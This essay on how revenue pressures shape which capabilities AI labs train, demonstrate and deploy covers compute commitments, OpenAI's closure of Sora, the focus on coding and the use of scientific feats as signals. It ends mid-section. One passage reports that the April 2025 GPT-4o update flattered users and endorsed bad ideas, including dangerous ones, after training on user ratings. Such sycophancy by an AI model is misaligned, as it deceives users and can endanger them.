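# Commercial incentives and AI labs' choice of capabilities: what gets demonstrated, what gets deployed, and what may be crowded out

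## Labs, revenue and the meaning of crowding out

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). People use these models to write software, do office work and answer questions, and researchers use them in biology, mathematics and computer security.

No lab can pursue all of this as hard as it would like. Training a model and running it for users both take compute, the capacity of specialised chips in large data centres. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and does not disclose how it divides that resource. Staff are scarce too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to the AI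 newsletter thezvi, and an engineer working full-time on a coding product has no time for drug discovery. Pursuing one capability therefore leaves less compute and staff time for others, and a lab that has to earn money will choose partly by what sells. The question is whether this pushes aside the uses of AI that would do the most good or helps pay for them.

### Where the money comes from

Until autumn 2026 outsiders knew the labs' finances mostly from leaks. On 26 October Anthropic filed its prospectus (Form S-1), the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so the press still gets its figures from investors and unnamed insiders.

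Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage. They pay per token, a small piece of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. Usage-based sales made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription instead. Large accounts matter most. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Much of the growth comes from writing software and office work.

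OpenAI has a much bigger consumer business. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest bring in no subscription revenue, and in 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI says its ad business recently reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article from December. OpenAI has also pushed hard to sell coding and productivity tools to companies, the market in which Anthropic overtook it.

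Google DeepMind differs from the other two labs because it belongs to Alphabet, whose advertising and cloud businesses can fund its research through years when its models do not cover their costs. Alphabet's accounts do not report what DeepMind's models earn, so there is no figure to compare with the other labs' revenue. The commercial pressure on DeepMind comes from within Alphabet, which has existing products to defend. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), warns investors about rivals of this kind, which own data centres, design chips and have "significantly greater financial resources".

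The two independent labs also depend on investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi notes, and a share sale in November brought in roughly $79 billion more. Two of its investors, Amazon and Google, also sell it compute, resell Claude to their cloud customers and compete with it.

### Revenue and run rate

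Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the figure for a year earlier. The third quarter alone brought $17.0 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. (The far larger net loss for the first half, $80.7 billion, is mostly an accounting charge for notes that investors can swap for shares, which gained value as the company did.)

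OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50%, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI's operating loss was therefore larger than its revenue, while Anthropic came close to breaking even.

News reports more often give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, not revenue already booked. OpenAI's published run rates conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 29 September that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, recounts that the Financial Times then put the September figure at nearly $50 billion, and that a day later Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion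 by the end of the year.

The lower number is better supported. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had ended the third quarter with annualized revenue close to $50 billion. It was still at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The quarterly revenue also fits. Ten billion dollars in a quarter averages $40 billion a year, and a business growing by half each quarter would finish that quarter at an annual pace of about $49 billion. The higher number may have been a year-end target passed on as a current figure, but no one has confirmed that.

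Run rates also depend on how each company calculates them. Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of consumption fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees times 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), so a temporary rise in usage is projected over a full year. OpenAI also combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, but the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so small gaps between their run rates mean little.

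### What the labs have promised to spend

Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank in the October filing, so journalists added up the contracts. Their totals ranged from about $450 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that two of the estimates were calculated on different bases, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says that its own total depends on how the commitments are counted. Anthropic then supplied a figure on 2 November, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and raised it on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

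| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, in thezvi | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable |
| Roughly $500 billion | Los Angeles Times | Chip and data-centre deals, including $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, in IBTimes UK | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft; about 80% non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
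| Over $600 billion, or about $750 billion | NDTV Profit | Existing commitments; the higher figure adds deals still under negotiation |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal with a named amount in the October filing: minimums, caps and estimates together |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November, in Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November, in Observer | Purchase commitments and leases, updated |

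Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the one to use, but some of it is less firm than the rest. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that carry termination rights or still depend on some condition, which leaves roughly $682 billion in arrangements that do not. The Los Angeles Times lists the SpaceXAI contract among the non-cancellable deals, but under the terms Tom's Hardware reports, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The total also excludes contracts without fixed amounts, which Anthropic expects could cost a further $150 billion to $175 billion.

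Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030, and much of the rest runs as late as 2045. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of this decade, according to the Wall Street Journal. If the two counts are roughly comparable, OpenAI has more to pay in the near term and less revenue to cover it.

### Fixed bills, variable revenue

Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic must pay a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the computing capacity, and it can end a contract only if the supplier materially breaches it and fails to fix the breach. But Anthropic told investors that many of its own customers can reduce or stop their spending "at any time and for any reason". Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

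Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year for compute and sells $12 billion of services. If sales drop by a quarter, to $9 billion, the lab still owes $10 billion, and its $2 billion surplus becomes a $1 billion deficit. If it rented compute by the hour, it could cut its costs as sales fell. Because its bill is fixed, it has to find new buyers instead, and almost any paying use of an idle chip improves its accounts.

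Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year to 30 September 2027. Four quarters of revenue like its latest would bring in about $68 billion, which wouldn't cover those commitments, let alone salaries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and OpenAI reports more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so neither is about to run out of money. But reserves of that size cover a couple of years of payments at most, and investors will add to them only if they expect the sales to come.

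So far Anthropic has had too little compute. It says that customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than its long-term deals, and this was the main reason it gave for the operating loss. During a shortage, a chip running a biology experiment can't be used to serve customers. The lost revenue can be large, because Anthropic earned about $7 in the first half of 2026 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. But that is an average, and the next dollar of capacity might earn much less.

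In a glut, by contrast, lending a university capacity that nobody wants to buy would cost a lab almost nothing, because the lab has already paid for it. The lab would also have a strong motive to cut prices until paying customers used that capacity. Price cuts and contractual discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

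### Training, showing and deploying

Commercial pressure can act on three separate decisions, and arguments about the labs often run them together.

A lab first chooses the data, the practice tasks and the size of the model. It then commits compute for weeks or months, with "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed," as Anthropic warns. Training a model heavily on programming exercises will probably make it better at programming, and may also make it better at biology.

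When a lab decides what to show, it chooses a capability demonstration, which can be a benchmark score (a result on a standard test), a solved mathematical problem, a staged demo or a published incident. This can take little work, because a few successful runs may be enough for a headline.

Deployment means making a model or product available to users, which includes setting its price and deciding who can use it. Observer reports that the model Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 comes in two versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic made quite different decisions about access to each, and only organisations it has vetted can use Mythos, through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Deployment also keeps costing money, since every answer takes compute.

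An announcement that a model has proved a theorem is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians will get access to the model or that the next training run will contain more mathematics than the last. Labs also deploy capabilities that customers want without seeing a spectacular demonstration. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra does high-volume chores such as invoice processing, and OpenAI priced it at half the cost of two of its other models.

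### Beneficial applications and two kinds of crowding out

A beneficial application is a use of AI whose value to society is much larger than what the seller can charge for it. Examples include finding a cheap treatment for a disease that mainly affects very poor people and repairing security flaws in free software that much of the internet runs on. Invoice processing is useful but doesn't qualify, because the buyer can see the saving and will pay for a good part of it. The definition concerns the gap between value and price, so selling well doesn't count against a product.

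Crowding out can then mean two things. Absolute crowding out occurs when a beneficial application receives fewer resources than it would have without the commercial pressure. Relative crowding out occurs when its share of resources falls, though the amount may rise. Write C for a lab's total compute and s for the share that goes to the beneficial application, with the subscript 1 for the actual world and 0 for the world without the pressure:

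- Relative crowding out: s₁ < s₀
- Absolute crowding out: s₁C₁ < s₀C₀

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for disease research. Commercial success then lets it expand to 1,000 units, of which it uses 50 for disease research. The share has fallen from 20% to 5%, but the amount has more than doubled. The amount would fall only if the share shrank by a larger factor than the total grew, which here means falling below 2%.

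Anthropic's accounts allow a crude version of this test. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware, training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2025, about 52%, and at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion a year later, about 66%. Serving paying customers did not reduce research as a whole, in amount or in share, which is evidence against the simplest version of crowding out. But the accounts do not separate research on a better coding model from research on proteins, so they cannot show whether one crowded out the other.

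They also compare one year with the next, whereas the definitions call for a comparison with a world without commercial pressure, which nobody can observe. The answer depends heavily on how that world is defined. If it has no investors who expect a return, Anthropic would hardly have raised $141.1 billion, so C₀ is small and absolute crowding out is very hard to show. If it has the same data centres but managers who can ignore revenue, perhaps because a government pays the bills, then C₀ equals C₁ and any loss of share is also a loss of compute. A full account would also include effects outside the lab, since Anthropic competes for scarce chips and some of those it leases might otherwise have gone to a hospital or a university.

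On one view, markets steer labs away from the most valuable uses of AI. Labs with fixed bills have reason to build what customers will pay for soon, rather than a cure that mostly helps people without money or a defence that protects everyone at once. The Los Angeles Times column also casts doubt on companies' promises, citing Google, which went public under the motto "Don't be evil" and faced federal privacy charges seven years later. The comparison is a fair warning about commercial impulses, but it concerns misconduct and is little evidence of how a company divides its research.

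The opposing view is that markets fund those uses. Coding customers pay for general models that can also do biology, and no charity or ministry has offered comparable sums. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued along these lines after the November listing. He spoke of AI speeding up medicine and said the money put the company in a stronger position and "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has an obvious interest in saying so. The two views can both be true, because those uses may get a smaller share of a lab's resources but a larger total amount. A lab could largely settle the question in its own case by publishing how much compute each purpose receives.

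## How revenue decides which capabilities get computing power

Outsiders have to use prices, closures and what managers tell their staff to infer how a lab divides its compute. That evidence is easier to interpret when compared with a simple description of what a lab would do if it cared only about revenue.

### Dividing compute among products

Suppose a lab has C units of compute and several products. Product i receives xᵢ units and earns aᵢ√xᵢ. The number aᵢ measures how strongly customers' spending responds to compute put into that product. The square root builds in diminishing returns: four times the compute brings only twice the revenue, because the lab makes the most profitable improvements first. The lab then chooses the amounts to maximise

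a₁√x₁ + a₂√x₂ + …, with x₁ + x₂ + … = C

One more unit of compute in product i brings in about aᵢ / (2√xᵢ). If that figure were higher for coding than for chat, the lab could earn more by moving a unit from chat to coding. At the best split it must therefore be the same for every product. Call the common value λ. Then √xᵢ = aᵢ / 2λ, which makes xᵢ proportional to aᵢ², and because the amounts add up to C,

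xᵢ = C × aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

The squaring has a large effect. A product that earns half as much from the same compute gets a quarter as much of it.

This invented example has three products and C = 140. The only change in the second case is that customers are keener on coding. Figures are rounded.

| Product | a | Compute | Revenue | New a | New compute | New revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
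| Coding | 10 | 100 | 100 | 14 | 116.3 | 151.0 |
| Chat | 6 | 36 | 36 | 6 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| Science tool | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The science tool loses about two-fifths of its compute, even though it works as well as before and its customers would pay just as much for it. This happens because the last unit of compute in each product now has to earn 0.65, up from 0.50.

The formula never cuts a product's compute to zero. Real labs do close products, because every product has overheads, such as engineers and managers' time, however little compute it uses. In the example, keeping the science tool adds about 2.0 to the lab's total revenue at first, but only about 1.5 after coding improves, because the chips it uses could then earn more elsewhere. If the tool costs 1.8 a year to keep open, the lab keeps it in the first case and closes it in the second.

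Growth can undo the loss. If the lab spends its new coding revenue on chips and raises C from 140 to 236, the science tool gets its 4 units back, though its share is then 1.7% instead of 2.9%. The tool would be crowded out in relative but not absolute terms. However, labs have to book much of their capacity years ahead, so the tool may go without those units for a long time first.

The formula is a simplification. It treats products as separate, although one training run can improve several of them. It also assumes that managers know each value of *a*, but in practice they guess, and a rival's sales are among the best evidence they have.

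### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

In 2025, OpenAI launched the Sora video app, a web browser called Atlas and shopping features in ChatGPT, while also working on a hardware device. Sam Altman, its chief executive, compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups" inside the company.

On 16 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff at a company-wide meeting that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* (2026). She wanted the company to concentrate on coding and business users and called Anthropic's success with them a "wake-up call". Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were already reviewing which areas to scale back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy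 to focus on coding tools*.

Anthropic's revenue growth explains the urgency. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, when OpenAI's was $24 billion, according to *High-wire act*, a New York Times article in DT Next. Accounting differences may explain part of the gap between the companies, but not the tripling of Anthropic's run rate in about four months. In the formula's terms, OpenAI had learned that the a for coding was much higher than it had assumed. It could have looked for a less crowded market, but it evidently judged the demand for coding large enough for both companies.

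Current and former employees told the Journal that the number of projects under the old strategy had led to a lack of focus and that the company's direction was sometimes hard to follow. Managers often moved compute between teams at short notice. The Sora team sat in the research department even though it was responsible for one of OpenAI's most prominent products. Six current and former employees told the New York Times that ChatGPT's early success had given Altman a false sense of security, which allowed distractions. Some of these people may have been defending their own projects or airing grudges, but the two newspapers' accounts agree.

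Sora, OpenAI's video-generation app, was the most prominent product to be cut. It came out in September 2025, briefly topped Apple's App Store and then stopped growing. In mid-March 2026, OpenAI was still reportedly planning to move video generation into ChatGPT. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that by 25 March the company had announced it would close both the app and the interface that let other companies use its technology. Disney had agreed to a three-year deal to license more than 200 characters to Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but the closure ended the deal before any money changed hands.

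OpenAI explained the Sora shutdown as a decision about compute. A spokesperson told the Journal that a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute" would let the company grow and serve businesses and developers more efficiently, according to Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*. The Journal reported that executives wanted the chips for coding and business products based on a forthcoming model code-named Spud. City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, spoke of "hard choices" about where to use capacity.

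OpenAI may have had other reasons. Film studios had complained of copyright infringement, users had made deepfakes of real people, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Journal concluded that neither the legal trouble nor the size of the bills had prompted the decision. Much of the coverage repeats the Journal's reporting, so the number of articles adds little evidence. The on-record statements from the spokesperson and from Friar are stronger evidence, and both point to scarce chips. A video app with flat usage and heavy computing needs is also the sort of product that the formula would shrink.

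Compute was scarce at other labs too, but they decided differently. *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, published by The Information in October, reported that xAI and Google had continued with video and that OpenAI meant to bring Sora back. OpenAI's March decision on Sora therefore seems to have depended on how much it could earn by using the model's chips for other work that spring, and the company does not appear to have given up on video for good.

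OpenAI also halted Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT, and a planned "adult mode" for sexual conversation. The Indian Express (2026) reported in April that both had been stopped indefinitely. None of these three products is a strong candidate for a beneficial application, and some people will think the world is better off without endless synthetic video. Commercial pressure can end frivolous uses of compute as well as valuable ones. But the same round of cuts also broke up OpenAI for Science, the company's scientific research group, whose staff moved to other teams.

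### The robotics team

In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded another unit, its stand-alone robotics team, and gave a different kind of reason (Shao 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Fortune). The robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Chen, and the hardware and applied staff went to a division under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The decision was so recent that the booth OpenAI had reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week stood empty.

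OpenAI said that it was trying to speed robotics up. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robot control on models like Sora, which have to represent something of how objects move to produce realistic video. This matches a spokesperson's statement in March that Sora's researchers would continue with world simulation "to advance robotics", quoted in Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?*. Since then, OpenAI said, general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, had proved able to control robots directly. If so, it makes less sense to have a separate team building separate models.

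Guanya Shi, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, read the move the same way and thought OpenAI now saw robotics as "no longer a special problem". Researchers outside the usual robotics programmes have also been surprised by how well Astra performs when they connect it to a robot. OpenAI had closed a robotics team for technical reasons before, in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later cited a shortage of robot data and a more efficient path to general AI through other methods. Chatbot revenue cannot have driven that decision, because ChatGPT did not exist until two years later.

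Shao also notes that OpenAI is under pressure to cut its losses, which gives it a reason to prefer the flattering explanation. The financial and technical motives are hard to separate here because both are reasons to use the general model for robots. Coding and business customers already pay for that model's training, so using it for robots costs OpenAI far less than training a second one. The plan would still work only if the technical claim were true.

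Later events could help show which explanation is right. OpenAI says it is still developing a humanoid robot, and Altman has aimed for a first public demonstration in 2027. The technical explanation will look right if the demonstration happens and the reassigned researchers are still working on robots, but the closure will look like a cut if they have moved to coding products. For now, the robotics case is decent evidence that not every closure is mainly commercial, and much weaker evidence of retreat than the Sora case.

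### Why coding comes out ahead

Anthropic chose to focus on coding early and has kept that focus. According to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, it has declined to build image generators, browsers or shopping tools. EMARKETER expected only 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. Yet in the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was much higher than OpenAI's. Several features of coding help explain how Anthropic can earn so much with so few users.

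Buyers can check whether a coding tool works. Engineers routinely write tests that show within minutes whether a change has broken something, while judging a legal memo takes a lawyer's time and finding out whether a proposed drug works can take years. Code that passes its tests may still be badly designed, but a company can usually tell fairly soon whether the tool is worth its price. Tests are just as useful in training. A lab can set a model thousands of programming problems, run the answers and reinforce the ones that work, without paying an expert to grade each one. Compute spent on coding therefore tends to produce improvements that customers notice, which is what a high a means.

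Coding also uses many tokens. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025, is an agent, meaning a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It plans a change, writes it, tests it and fixes what fails, and the customer pays for the tokens at every step. By contrast, employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for something other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

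The labs also use their own coding tools heavily. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the prospectus as reported in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). But Anthropic does not define a contribution or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human corrections. No outsider has checked the records, and Anthropic benefits from high figures because it sells Claude. The amount of code written is also a poor measure of progress.

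Even a much smaller effect would matter, though. Claude helps to run experiments, prepare training data and write the software Anthropic uses to build the next Claude, a process the company calls "closing the loop". Anthropic credits this with advances that let it train and run models on less compute. In the formula, such advances work like an increase in C, which benefits every product, including the science tool. Coding is therefore worth more to a lab than the revenue it brings in. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, this loop is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close it.

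Labs prioritize coding partly as a research strategy, so revenue alone can't explain the choice. A lab with no customers and a mission to cure diseases might also train its models hard on programming, because better programming would speed up its other research. It would probably not build a billing system or a sales force, and it would stop improving its models' coding sooner than a commercial lab would.

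Coding has also been a route to other products. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic developed strong coding first because it enables sophisticated use of other software and let the company test products on technical customers before offering them more widely. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, and it claims in the prospectus that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after release. NASA engineers have used Claude Code to write navigation commands for a Mars rover, an example Anthropic chose to show investors. This is a small spillover, a benefit to one application from capability that another paid for.

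### A few large customers

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small part of its customer base. Accounts that spend at least $100,000 a year supplied $12 billion, or 74% of revenue, in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). The five biggest customers supplied a quarter of the first nine months' revenue of about $33 billion, so they paid roughly $8 billion, an average of more than $1.6 billion each.

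Anthropic does not name them. The dependence has eased a little. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, and that no customer accounted for more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic expects to keep earning a significant portion of its revenue from a limited number of customers, and it told investors that some of them may come to account for a larger share.

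Concentrated revenue can affect what a lab trains. If a customer worth $1.6 billion asks for a model that handles very large codebases better, the lab can estimate how much revenue it would risk by ignoring the request. A thousand hospitals that each spend $10,000 are worth $10 million together and have no shared purchasing manager to make requests for them. It is unknown whether any of the five customers has changed what Anthropic trains. Their influence could also be helpful, since a large company with a lot to lose may insist on reliability and security.

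About 48% of Anthropic's sales between January and September went through cloud providers, chiefly Amazon and Google. These providers collect the payments, and Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. They can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, which could affect how much computing power they provide to it. Because Amazon and Google also compete with Anthropic in AI, Anthropic warns that these relationships may create conflicts of interest.

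### Tokens, subscriptions and advertising

Two labs with equal revenue can still have different incentives if they charge in different ways. Suppose each task a customer runs costs the lab 50 cents in compute. On a $20 monthly subscription, the lab makes $15 if the customer runs ten tasks a month and loses $10 if the customer runs sixty. At a price of $1 per task, the lab makes $30 on the same sixty tasks. A lab that charges by consumption therefore wants agents that run for hours, while a lab that sells subscriptions wants customers who like the product enough to renew but don't use it too much. A lab that sells advertising also has a reason to want frequent visits, since each one is a chance to show an ad.

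In April 2026, Anthropic, which already earned most of its revenue from usage, also moved large Claude Enterprise customers to usage-based pricing. LongPort's *Demand Surges, Computing Power Strained!* reports Anthropic's explanation that work was shifting from "fixed-seat productivity tools to agent applications". OpenAI made similar moves. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, says that both labs released higher-priced models that month and ended their deep discounts for business customers.

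Charging by the token gives a lab a reason to let its models use more tokens than a job needs. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that revenue rises when customers run more agents, with more steps and more tokens per task. Competition seems to limit this. Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and it would have little reason to lower that cost if customers couldn't switch to another provider.

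OpenAI has depended more on consumers, who supplied roughly 60% of its $13.1 billion revenue in 2025, according to City AM. An update in April 2025 showed how a consumer product can go wrong. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most people, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas, including dangerous ones. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The following week, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery under control. Trials with users had looked good, and OpenAI had given those results more weight than the misgivings of some expert testers.

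People who like an answer are more likely to return and to renew, so a rating button measures something close to what a subscription business needs. The episode shows that training on approval can make a model worse while its metrics improve. It does not show that OpenAI did this for money. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, and the company quickly and publicly reversed the change.

ChatGPT now carries ads, which bring in an annualized $3 billion, only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. That is less than $3 a year for each of the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT each week without paying, while a subscriber at $20 a month brings in $240 a year. Ad revenue at this level can pay for short, cheap answers but not for an agent that works for hours. Free users may therefore get models that are cheap to run and pleasant to return to, while paying users get the most capable systems.

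Advertising can reward useful answers instead of time spent. An ad for running shoes is worth most when someone has just asked which shoes to buy, and a useful answer brings that person back more reliably than a flattering one. The danger of rewarding time spent would grow if ads became a large part of OpenAI's revenue and user growth slowed, because getting more time from each user would then be the easiest way to sell more ads. Anthropic has stayed out of advertising, and its prospectus contains no advertising model, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

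The choice of market also affects safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares four markets for AI. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk and so are more likely to demand safe products. Consumers often can't judge the risks, and some of the harm falls on other people. A lab that uses its models internally has no outside buyer to satisfy, which makes misuse or loss of control harder for governments to notice. On this argument, OpenAI's turn towards business customers should have given it stronger reasons to make its products safe, but the growing internal use of coding agents should weaken the incentive for safety.

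### Willingness to pay as evidence of usefulness

Allocating computing power by revenue is arguably not a problem. A company that pays for a coding agent month after month probably gets something it values, so the computing power goes where people have shown a need. Managers who ignore revenue have to rely on their own taste, which in 2025 led OpenAI to build a social network for AI-generated video.

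The sales figures support this argument. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same customers were now spending about $900, counting those who had cut back or left. Many of them were free to stop at any time. Spending also kept rising after the labs withdrew their discounts, which is stronger evidence than growth at a subsidised price.

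But companies can be wrong about what they buy, especially when their competitors are all buying it. By June 2026 some companies were alarmed by their AI bills, and Altman called worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. That figure leaves out other benefits, such as writing more software with the same staff. Still, the survey is a reason to treat a surge in spending as buyers' forecast of how useful AI will be, which they may later revise.

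Payment can also understate usefulness. Many people who use ChatGPT for free presumably find it very useful, and a student who can't spare $20 a month may gain more from an explanation of algebra than a bank gains from a slightly faster report. Labs will still devote more compute to the bank's needs because it can pay more. Willingness to pay is therefore fairly good evidence that coding agents are useful, but much weaker evidence that they are more useful than whatever else the lab could have done with the chips.

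## Scientific and mathematical feats as signals to investors, customers and recruits

Labs also spend compute on results that no customer has ordered. In September 2026 OpenAI ran thousands of AI agents for 88 hours on a question about fluids that mathematicians had failed to settle in about 90 years. The answer carries a $1 million prize, but the attempt cost several times as much, and OpenAI said it would not claim the money. The model that did the work was not for sale either. A lab that cared only about revenue might still do this, because outsiders can learn something about its models from such a feat that they would struggle to learn otherwise.

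### Spence's signalling argument

Every lab says its models are excellent, so an investor learns nothing from the claim alone. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence studied the same problem in hiring, where employers can't see how able applicants are and all applicants have a reason to call themselves able. He asked when a qualification could help employers tell more able applicants from less able ones, even if earning it taught them nothing useful.

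In his simplest example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. Studying is harder for the others, so y units of education cost them y but cost an able worker only y/2. Employers pay 2 to workers with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

- An able worker gets the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2.
- A less able worker doesn't bother if 2 − y* < 1, so y* must be above 1.

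Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, since everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one. The requirement works as a signal because meeting it costs weaker workers more.

The same condition applies to labs. Write B for what a lab gains if outsiders believe its models are strong, and c for the expected cost of a feat. The feat separates strong labs from weak ones when

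c(strong) < B < c(weak)

Suppose each attempt at a famous problem costs $10 million. A lab with a strong model that succeeds half the time will spend $20 million on average to solve it, while a lab with a weak model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will spend $1 billion. If the reputation gained from solving it is worth $200 million, only the lab with the strong model will try.

If the reputation is worth $5 billion, the weak lab will attempt the feat too, and its occasional success will mislead people. Stakes of that size are realistic, since investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion and half a percent of that is over $5 billion. With so much at stake, a feat distinguishes the stronger lab only if the weaker one has practically no chance of achieving it at any price, or would take so long that people would no longer care.

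A famous proof is also better evidence that a company is among the leading labs than that it is ahead of the others. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported mathematical advances. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomial functions.

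The points above apply to real feats. A lab can announce a false one with almost no effort, so the signal's credibility also depends on whether someone outside the lab can check the claim.

### What each audience can learn

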